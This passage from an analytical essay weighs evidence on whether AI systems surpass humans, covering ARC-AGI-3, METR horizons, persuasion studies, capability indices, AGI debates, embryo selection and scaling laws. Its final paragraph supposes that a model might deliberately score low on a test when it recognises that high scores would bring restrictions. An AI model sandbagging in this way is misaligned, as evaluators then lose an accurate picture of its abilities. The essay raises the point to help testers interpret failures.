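The extra 15 per cent can only make up for a weak level elsewhere in the same game. In a game with five levels, a model that scores 115 per cent on the first four needs only 70 per cent on the last to reach 100 overall, which it would get by using about 20 per cent more actions than the baseline. A model can therefore get a near-perfect total while doing slightly worse than the baseline on some levels. The designers chose the cap so that one lucky shortcut couldn't distort the result, which is sensible for a test of whether models have caught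 up with people. But the forum critic momom2 is right, in *momom2's shortform*, that the cap prevents the test from measuring anything beyond that.

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the baseline for a level is the middle player among those who completed it, rather than the best. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player but changed this partly because an unlucky early choice on one level could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. momom2 adds that a game qualified if at least two of the ten people solved it. "Humans solve 100 per cent of the games" therefore means that every game had some successful players, not that one person could solve them all.

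Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. It presumably did so with the Provider Adapter harness, since such a record would give a total score well above 62.7. The result is good evidence that Astra plays more efficiently than a typical person, but it doesn't show by how much. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length before a move without adding to its count. The 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. A person would play for much less, so people are probably still ahead on cost.

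A jump from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months on unfamiliar games may well be a general gain. But the designers warn that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games. The private games would then be new in their details but familiar in kind, much as every list of digits was new to S.F. The score is consistent with both explanations, and a test on a very different unfamiliar task would help distinguish them.

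### Tasks that take people hours or weeks

METR, another non-profit organisation, measures how long a task a model can manage. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

- $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing it.
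- $H$ is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which that chance is 50 per cent.
- $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Near that limit, one more success can change the estimate by many hours. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a set each take people 16 hours, and $\beta$ is 1. If a model completes seven of them, its estimated horizon is 16 × 7/3, or about 37 hours. If it completes eight, the estimate is 16 × 8/2, or 64 hours. Both estimates extrapolate to tasks longer than any in the set, and both would change with a different value of $\beta$. METR needs longer tasks, which are expensive because it has to pay skilled people to do them.

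A long horizon does not imply a large lead over people. The horizon measures how long a task can get before the model fails too often. At that length, the model fails half of the tasks, and skilled people have shown that they can do them. Task length is the time a person needs, so the horizon would be the same whether the model finished a 16-hour task in one hour or in thirty.

On longer and less well-defined work, people still seem to be ahead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

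Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. Newer models might also do better. Still, this is one of the few tests where the model had to decide what was worth doing, and the judges knew the subject extremely well.

Other results fit with the agents' success at engineering. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. None of these results includes a comparison with a human team doing the same work in the same time, so they don't give an exact margin.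 But skilled people have searched Firefox and Linux for flaws for decades, so it would be hard to argue that the systems are merely average at finding them.

These tasks also have clear tests of success, so developers can train models on them automatically. It is much harder to train models this way to judge whether a piece of research is interesting.

### Persuading people and identifying cars

Models can also beat experts outside mathematics and software. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

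This is an unusually good comparison because the baseline is people skilled at persuasion, and the outcome is donations rather than test scores or a judge's opinion of the argument. Canvassers often work face to face, though, where being there in person may help them, so the lead might be smaller in that setting. Persuasion is also a fairly specific skill, and a person who is very good at raising money can be bad at managing it.

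General AI models do far worse than human experts at one task that most people would consider much easier than proving theorems. Partly (2026), a company that sells AI for car repairs, asked general models to identify the exact variant of a car from its identification number, using the open web. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Human experts were right on their first attempt for 232 of 250 cars, or about 93 per cent, and Partly's own specialist model was right 95 per cent of the time.

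The company was advertising its product, so it had an incentive to choose tasks on which general models do badly. Its own model had licensed manufacturers' data. If the human experts could consult trade catalogues, as they would at work, part of the gap comes from unequal access to information. A fairer test would give Fable the same catalogues. Even so, a garage that used Fable with only the open web would order many wrong parts.

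### The results side by side

| Test | Human baseline | Where AI stands | Could the test have shown more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying car variants | Human experts, about 93% right | Below people, at 20% | Yes |
| Open-ended research, two papers | The original authors | Below people | Yes |
| METR's long tasks | Skilled people who completed them | Below people in reliability on the longest tasks | No, unreliable above 16 hours |
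| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Middle player among those who finished | Below people or roughly level, at 62.7% | Only up to the baseline |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Same | Above most, on number of actions | No, the score stops at 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No matching score; specialists wrote the problems | Level with specialists; above most across the whole set | No, saturated |
| 68 Erdős problems | No known solutions | Above the best on 2, no advance on 66 | Yes |
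| Riemann Hypothesis | Over 160 years of attempts | Above the best, working with a mathematician | Not on this problem |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | None | Above the best in quantity; quality unsettled | Yes |
| Persuasion | Champion debaters and professional canvassers | Above the best tested | Probably |

Counting the rows would not give a meaningful figure for breadth. Researchers and companies chose these tests because the outcome would be interesting, and four of the ten are about mathematics. A meaningful figure would need a random sample from a stated range of tasks, and none of these results comes from such a sample.

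In the table, the performance of models from the same generation ranges from well below a parts specialist to beyond every mathematician who has tried a particular problem. It would be a mistake to take either end as typical. Tests with a ceiling don't show how far ahead some of the models are, so the evidence on margin is weakest where the margin may be large.

### Profiles and indices

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) deals with such uneven results by reporting a profile of scores across ten parts of human mental ability, drawn from a standard psychological theory of intelligence. The parts include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. Each counts for 10 per cent, and 100 per cent means matching a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading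 and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Aguilera Briones describes this profile as strong in knowledge-heavy areas but critically weak in some basic mental functions.

The profile is more informative than the total, since a model could score 90 per cent and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. But the scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so it tests for AGI and can't detect superintelligence. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics more than a year before the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so later progress in mathematics couldn't raise that part of the score.

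The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such limit. It combines results from many benchmarks, even when no model has taken all of them. In outline, it assumes:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}}$$

- $C$ is the model's capability.
- $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty.
- $k$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- $p$ is the score the model should get.

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This gives GPT-4 a capability of about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. These figures resemble IQs but are unrelated to them. Only the difference between $C$ and $D$ affects the predicted score, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would fit the data equally well. The scale has no natural zero and no point that represents a person. Epoch could add a human score by having people take the same benchmarks, but that score would depend on which people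 it chose. The index currently shows that Astra is well ahead of GPT-5, but it doesn't compare either model with people.

Other rankings have the same limitation, and they don't always agree. PYMNTS reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with a score of 65. In the last week of that month, the same model was eighth in the general ranking on Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists it at 1,502 points, against 1,527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Under the Elo formula, a 25-point lead means that users would prefer Gemini's answer about 54 times in 100. Fable was first in Arena's web design ranking. None of these rankings includes human competitors, and Arena's votes reflect which answers users like, which are not always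 the correct ones.

OpenAI has suggested something more basic. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls *perplexity* its closest approximation of "model IQ" and proposes using it, alongside other tests, to set shared safety thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

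Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and $N$ is the number of words. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the right word a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

Perplexity may be a good way to compare language models with each other, because predicting many kinds of text takes many kinds of knowledge, but it is a poor way to compare them with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even quite small models of the time. Those models often failed at simple arithmetic, so a lower perplexity than a human's is not enough to show superintelligence.

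This is a practical problem for OpenAI's proposal, which also calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Perplexity could define a threshold for one model relative to another, but a threshold relative to people would require showing which human abilities a model at a given perplexity exceeds, and by how much.

### Has superintelligence arrived?

After the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots can't do what an eight-year-old does without training (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

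Some users answered that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. They and LeCun can both be right, because he was referring to "level 5", driving anywhere in any conditions, while existing services could be excellent within the areas they cover. Another user objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair point about the baseline, since a teenager already knows what a pedestrian is before starting driving lessons.

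Much of this argument is about definitions. Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, and it isn't clear how much of driving or clearing a table counts as cognitive. LeCun's examples are much weaker if physical skill doesn't count. If it does, the gap is real but may be closing. PYMNTS reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, though this is another narrow task. LeCun is also talking about how quickly a system learns, whereas Musk is talking about what it has achieved.

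Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, makes a more careful case than Musk. He thinks superintelligence is approaching and argues that a lack of intelligence no longer prevents models from greatly surpassing people in every field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his view that models still need specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He reasons that the hardest competition problems already demanded more intellectual ability than most jobs do, and that models then became useful at those jobs as developers supplied the missing knowledge and tools.

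The car test fits Wang's explanation very well, since a model without the catalogues can't know which brake pads a car needs. The two rejected research papers fit it less well, because the agents could do the engineering but still produced work that experts wouldn't accept. Wang might reply that research judgement is also a kind of know-how. But if every failure counts as missing know-how, no result could show he is wrong.

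Researchers could test his explanation by giving a model the same data, tools and time as the experts in a field where it currently does badly, and seeing whether the gap disappears. If it does in most fields, he is right about the cause. The system still wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition yet, because that depends on how well it performs now, not how well it could perform with those resources.

OpenAI also writes of approaching superintelligence, and says it would rather never build it than give up human control. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He thinks some models are already superhuman in particular fields but struggle with tasks that people find fairly easy. His forecast can be checked in time if people agree beforehand on what would count as superintelligence.

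Executives stand to gain from these claims. The Riemann announcement came the week Anthropic's shares began trading, and Musk and Wang both run AI projects. Their interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't justify dismissing the proof, which volunteers independent of Anthropic have checked.

The view of Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind fits the table more closely. They consider today's models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They think AGI might be reached within a decade or less, and they treat superintelligence as a further stage. They also allow that progress could slow near the human level.

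ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, although Astra had just learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most of the people tested. This is consistent with its definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, because "any skill" covers much more than puzzle games. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the gap that remains between AI and AGI, so a perfect score means that this particular test no longer detects a gap.

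Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, also disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI. For years he has argued that such models are unreliable, state falsehoods with confidence, and cope badly with situations unlike those in their training data. The results of 2026 have weakened the last objection, since a model could hardly have copied its answers to the private games or the Riemann Hypothesis from its training text. His complaint about reliability holds up better, because METR's horizons are based on a 50% success rate, and a company relying on an accountant or a pilot wants a rate closer to 99%.

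If two people would predict the same results for a model on a given set of tasks, but only one of them calls it superintelligent, they disagree about the definition of the word and not about the facts.

| Disagreement | Facts or definitions? |
|---|---|
| Do driving and household work count? | Definitions |
| Is it enough to surpass people in a few very demanding fields? | Definitions |
| Does a person working with a model count as the system? | Definitions |
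| Should a test measure achievement or speed of learning? | Definitions |
| Would models match experts if they had the same data and tools? | Facts |
| Can models choose and carry out good research unaided? | Facts |
| How reliable are they on unfamiliar tasks? | Facts |
| When will they surpass people in the remaining fields? | Facts, once people agree on the fields |

Aguilera Briones found that whether current models count as AGI depends on the definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a psychological profile or on learning efficiency did not, and the result under economic definitions was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

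He concludes that more evidence about capabilities won't settle the dispute by itself. He is probably right about people who hold different definitions, but evidence can still change the verdict under each definition. On the learning-efficiency approach, he could cite a best 2025 competition score of 24 per cent on an earlier ARC benchmark. A year later Astra had nearly saturated the next version, so someone who had relied on the 24 per cent score as proof that AI learns inefficiently would need a new argument.

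## Whether a small gain can be an early sign

The best defence of the rat and cursor results is that they are only a beginning, and a beginning can be interesting without meeting any definition of superintelligence. The Wright brothers' first flight was important even though it lasted 12 seconds and the aircraft couldn't cross the Atlantic. But "beginning" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not be evidence for the others.

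### What "early sign" could mean

The boldest claim is that the rat is already a weak case of superintelligence. The Wrights' aircraft was a weak case of flying because it took off under its own power and its pilot controlled it, and later aircraft did the same for longer. Superintelligence requires breadth, so a weak case of it would be a small gain on many dissimilar tasks. The lever test and the cursor each involve only one task. The NR2B rats improved on several, but all were memory tests.

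A more cautious claim is that the result is a step toward superintelligence, even if it looks nothing like superintelligence itself. Tsvibt gives this some support. He thinks the main obstacle to adding long-distance connections within a brain is detailed engineering, which ordinary implant research has to do anyway. Longer-lasting electrodes developed for moving a cursor could therefore help someone who later wants to improve thinking.

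The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, warned against assuming that all progress is on the right path. He quoted his brother, who compared this assumption to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is on its way to the moon. The monkey does get closer, but better climbing will never take it there. To support the claim that a narrow gain is a step on the path to superintelligence, someone has to show that later stages can build on it without starting again.

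An approach can also reach its goal too late. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares augmented people with cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Engineers might eventually make such a horse as fast as a racing car, but they would build racing cars first.

The most modest claim is that a small gain shows some obstacle can be overcome, and a single success is enough to show this. The infrared experiments, for example, showed that an adult rat's brain can use a new kind of input. But one success doesn't show how many obstacles remain. If there are ten independent obstacles, each with a 50 per cent chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming them all is about 0.1 per cent. Removing one obstacle doubles that to about 0.2 per cent, which is still very low.

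The rat and cursor results are good evidence that some obstacles can be overcome, weak evidence of a path to superintelligence, and almost no evidence that anyone has a small amount of it.

### When a small gain supports a forecast

Whether a small gain is an early sign of a large one depends partly on how the trend continues, and a single measurement is compatible with almost any trend. Suppose one unit of some treatment raises a score by 4 points. If every further unit adds another 4, ten units will add 40. If each adds half as much as the one before, the total will never reach 8. Measuring the effect of two units would start to separate these possibilities, since the total gain would be 8 points in the first case and 6 in the second.

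Knowing how an input affects performance also lets us forecast what more of that input will do. If scores rise every year but nobody knows whether better electrodes, better software or easier tests are responsible, there is little reason to expect the next investment in electrodes to have the same effect.

Even a good forecast may apply to only one task. S.F.'s digit span was measured many times over two years, and it rose with a clear input, his hours of practice. Extrapolating that trend would have correctly predicted a longer digit span but shown nothing about his reasoning. A forecast of general ability should be based on gains on tasks that nobody trained for.

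Finally, performance should not be close to a known limit. Scores on the lever test cannot exceed 100 per cent. Cursor speeds have risen across several trials, but the fastest reported users are already close to the speed of people using a mouse, and people may seldom need to convey information much faster than that.

For changes to the brain, tsvibt discusses a more general limit called Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change that raised intelligence but didn't, the change would probably have harmed survival or reproduction. The extra NR2B gene may be harmful in this way, because the young brain already makes plenty of NR2B and later makes less. In 2001, Wei and colleagues reported that mice with the extra gene were more sensitive to lasting pain.

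The law has several exceptions. A brain that needs more energy is less of a disadvantage when food is plentiful, and evolution never had metal wires to work with. Implants may therefore offer more room for improvement than changes that evolution could easily have tried.

This kind of forecasting works better for some routes to superintelligence than for others. According to the summary in *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks enough incremental progress would produce both brain emulation and biological enhancement, while the path to AI is less clear and may involve sudden jumps. Embryo selection and language models are a good test of this contrast.

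### Choosing the best of several embryos

In IVF, doctors usually have several embryos and transfer one. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much average IQ would rise if parents chose the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence. Their figures follow from a simple formula:

$$G=m_n\times 15\sqrt{\frac{r}{2}}$$

- $G$ is the expected gain in IQ points over an embryo chosen at random.
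- $m_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.
- $r$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score can predict. The formula halves it because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings.
- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population.

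If genetic scores capture half of the variation in IQ, the predicted IQs of embryos from the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom's table uses this value. Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an expected gain of 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points.

Turley and colleagues (2021) explain why the comparison should be with a random embryo. Parents who don't select would rarely get the worst embryo, so a seller could overstate the benefit by advertising the gap between the best and worst, which for ten embryos would be 23 points.

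Later estimates of $r$ are lower. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen put the share at 33 per cent or more, which gives about 9 points for the best of ten. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings that suggests a maximum of 14 per cent, and gives 4.9 per cent for the scores available at the time. The table applies the formula to all four shares.

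| Share of IQ variation predicted | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom) | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| 33% (Gwern) | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 19.7 |
| 14% (maximum from sibling study) | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 4.9% (available scores) | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 |

Sibling studies give lower figures partly because parents shape their children's home life as well as their genes. A score built from the whole population can pick up the effects of growing up in a better-off family, which don't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* reports that breast-cancer scores also work less well among relatives. But a short or unreliable IQ test makes genes look less important than they are. Gwern estimates that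 better tests would raise his 33 per cent to at least 44, so the true maximum may be above 14 per cent.

The relation between input and gain is unusually clear for embryo selection, although the figures in the table are calculations, not IQ scores of selected children. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* describes one check, in which researchers confirmed the theory using data from large families. The gain would probably also be fairly broad, because a selected child would differ from its siblings in the way siblings ordinarily differ, and ordinary differences between people produce the common factor in test scores. There is therefore more reason to expect a general gain from embryo selection than from S.F.'s trick or the lever implant.

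But under the same formula, returns diminish. With Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, the first ten embryos add 11.5 points, the next ninety add 7.3, and the next nine hundred add only 5.5. Even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for one couple. The combined gain of about 24 points would still leave the average selected child well within the human range, so by extrapolating from a small success here, we can forecast fairly confidently that ordinary embryo selection will not produce superintelligence.

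Repeated selection could produce larger gains. Researchers would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from these, and select again, without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain at less than 65 points after five such rounds and less than 130 after ten. Tsvibt estimates that strong genetic selection could add about 50 points even with existing genetic scores. But he says the main bottleneck is giving the resulting cells the chemical settings they need to develop normally, which nobody fully understands how to do.

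The forecast for repeated selection is much less well supported than the one for a single round. It depends on a technique that doesn't yet work in people and on genetic effects continuing to add up in combinations that no human has ever had. Repeated selection is a path in tsvibt and Bostrom's sense, but a 4-point gain from choosing between two embryos can't show that the later rounds would work.

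Forecasts about the scores themselves have a mixed record. A commenter in *SRG 4* noted in 2014 that raising the sample from 130,000 to 250,000 people had increased the share of height variation that genes could predict from 13 to 29 per cent. The commenter expected a sample ten times larger to capture almost all of the roughly 50 per cent that common variants seemed to explain. In 2022 a study of 5.4 million people reached about 40 per cent. That forecast, which was based on measured points and a known limit, did quite well. The further expectation that IQ would behave like height has done less well so far.

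### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the game-playing programs

Language models offer the opposite kind of early evidence, which is poor performance on many tasks. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in text from the web, then tested it on other tasks without further training. GPT-2 answered 4.1 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest of its four versions got less than 1 per cent. Its French-to-English translations were poor, and its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

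In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for how prediction improves with size:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, $N_c$ is a constant, and $L$ is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The formula holds as long as the model also has enough text and computing power. A model ten times larger should have an $L$ about 16 per cent lower. GPT-3, which appeared that May, had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The formula predicts that an increase of that size will lower $L$ by about 30 per cent, and the trend continued with only small deviations.

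GPT-3 correctly answered 14.6 per cent of the same factual questions without examples and 29.9 per cent with examples in its instructions. It also added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when given examples, while the next-largest version was right only about half the time. But GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The formula had predicted the improvement in word prediction, but not which abilities would follow or when.

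By mid-2020, researchers had results from models of many sizes, a published relation between a model's size and how well it predicted text, and gains on tasks the models had not been trained for. Nobody had identified a nearby limit, although larger models were expensive and needed more text. It was reasonable to expect the gains to continue, but not to be certain that they would reach human level.

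The game-playing programs of the same years were far more impressive on their own tasks. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank at StarCraft II. But neither could answer factual questions, which GPT-2 could do, though badly. Since the leading general systems of 2026 are language models, weak performance across many tasks looks like a better early sign than strong performance on one.

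That conclusion is easy to reach in hindsight, but it didn't seem obvious at the time. More than a year after GPT-3, Katja Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI, still contrasted a future danger with "a finicky and expensive bad writing generator".

Other systems that were broad but weak also led to much less. The General Problem Solver, begun by Herbert Simon and colleagues in the 1950s, used one method for logic and several puzzles but struggled with larger problems. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single network to play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks, often at a modest level, but the leading general systems developed from language models instead.

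The game-playing programs also contributed more than the simple comparison suggests, because they relied on learning by trial and error, which became a major part of training language models to reason. A fair test would list every broad and narrow system known on some date, apply a rule for choosing between them, and count how often the rule picked the right ones. On present evidence, weak performance across many tasks seems a better sign of later broad ability when it improves predictably with something developers can increase, though this conclusion rests on one great success.

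The method behind a narrow result can matter too. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky took Deep Blue's victory over a human champion as showing mainly that a computer could play chess without techniques that generalise easily. AlphaGo's victory over a human champion at Go suggested to him that available AI techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected, because its designers had used fairly general methods.

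Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, also explains why first successes tend to mislead. People don't know how hard each task is, so the first impressive tasks that AI does will usually be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose experts think ten tasks each require an ability of 100, but the true requirements range from 40 to 160. The first success will be on the task that requires 40, and observers will credit the system with an ability of 100. The same caution applies to memory implants, since researchers start with the functions that look easiest to record and stimulate.

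### Whether everyone will recognise the signs in time

Yudkowsky's larger argument is that there will be no agreed warning before AGI arrives. He starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm makes it respectable to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He considers the alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door.

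Yudkowsky argues that progress in AI will produce many ambiguous signs but no clear alarm. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky concedes that other people said "fifty years" and were right. But if experts feel much the same when an invention is two years away as when it is fifty, their feeling that it is distant has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

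Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers have a particular reason to be late. Companies pay them to do whatever is hard with current tools, so the work always feels difficult, even as better tools make last year's problems easy. People outside the leading project know still less. He also cites a 2017 survey in which researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked about every *occupation*, gave the same chance within 121 years. One commenter points out that the second group had first answered questions about individual occupations, which may have pushed their estimate later.

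At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then between 50 and 60 per cent. Yudkowsky told the story to show how little the panel's confidence rested on concrete forecasts, but this forecast seems to have held for the two years, though not for much longer. GPT-2 scored about 71 per cent in February 2019, and researchers reported 90 per cent that summer.

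Grace disputes the account of alarms and doubts that societies usually need one. In videos she discusses, people stay where they are even when a real alarm rings. She thinks evidence usually builds up, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others gradually join them. She points out that people could come to believe the world is round without any single event making it safe for everyone to say so. She agrees that fear of embarrassment slows this process, but thinks reducing that fear would be better than waiting for an alarm.

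A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a forum version of Grace's essay, replied that the rarity of natural alarms supports Yudkowsky's view, because shared signals take effort to set up and won't exist for a danger on which nobody has made that effort. More practically, a commenter on Yudkowsky's own essay suggested asking researchers to name their personal alarms in advance and say how much warning each would give.

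The computer scientist Oren Etzioni is more optimistic and has argued that certain achievements would warn of AGI, like canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni* points out that there may not be much time between the canaries and AGI. The record of such milestones is also discouraging. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as milestones people had proposed, and says that AI has now reached them without convincing most people that AGI is imminent.

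Yudkowsky has been right so far about the lack of agreement, since people still dispute whether any of the leading models of 2026 counts as AGI. His claim is about general agreement, though, and a person can have good evidence long before everyone else agrees. Writing down a test and its passing score beforehand won't force a sceptic to accept the result, but it makes it harder for either side to change the standard afterwards.

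### What a failed test shows

A system may score well below its ability on such a test because of the conditions it was tested under, which makes a failure weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. A rat that isn't thirsty may ignore a water reward, and a person may do badly because the instructions are confusing. An AI model may lack a tool or lose its earlier reasoning between moves, as happened in the puzzle games.

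Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has some ability. Without the ability, it passes the test 5 per cent of the time. If test conditions are good, a system with the ability passes 95 per cent of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that the system has it from 50 to 5 per cent. If poor conditions reduce that pass rate to 60 per cent, a failure lowers the probability only to about 30 per cent. Repeating the test helps only if the conditions change, because ten failures with the same tool missing provide little more evidence than one.

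A system might also score low deliberately if it recognised that it was being tested and a high score would lead to restrictions. It might then fail whether or not it had the ability, so testers would learn almost nothing from the failure. They could offer better tools, more practice or a reason to do well. If the score rises, the earlier result was too low, and if not, the case for a real limit is stronger, though still weaker than the case for an ability the system has shown.
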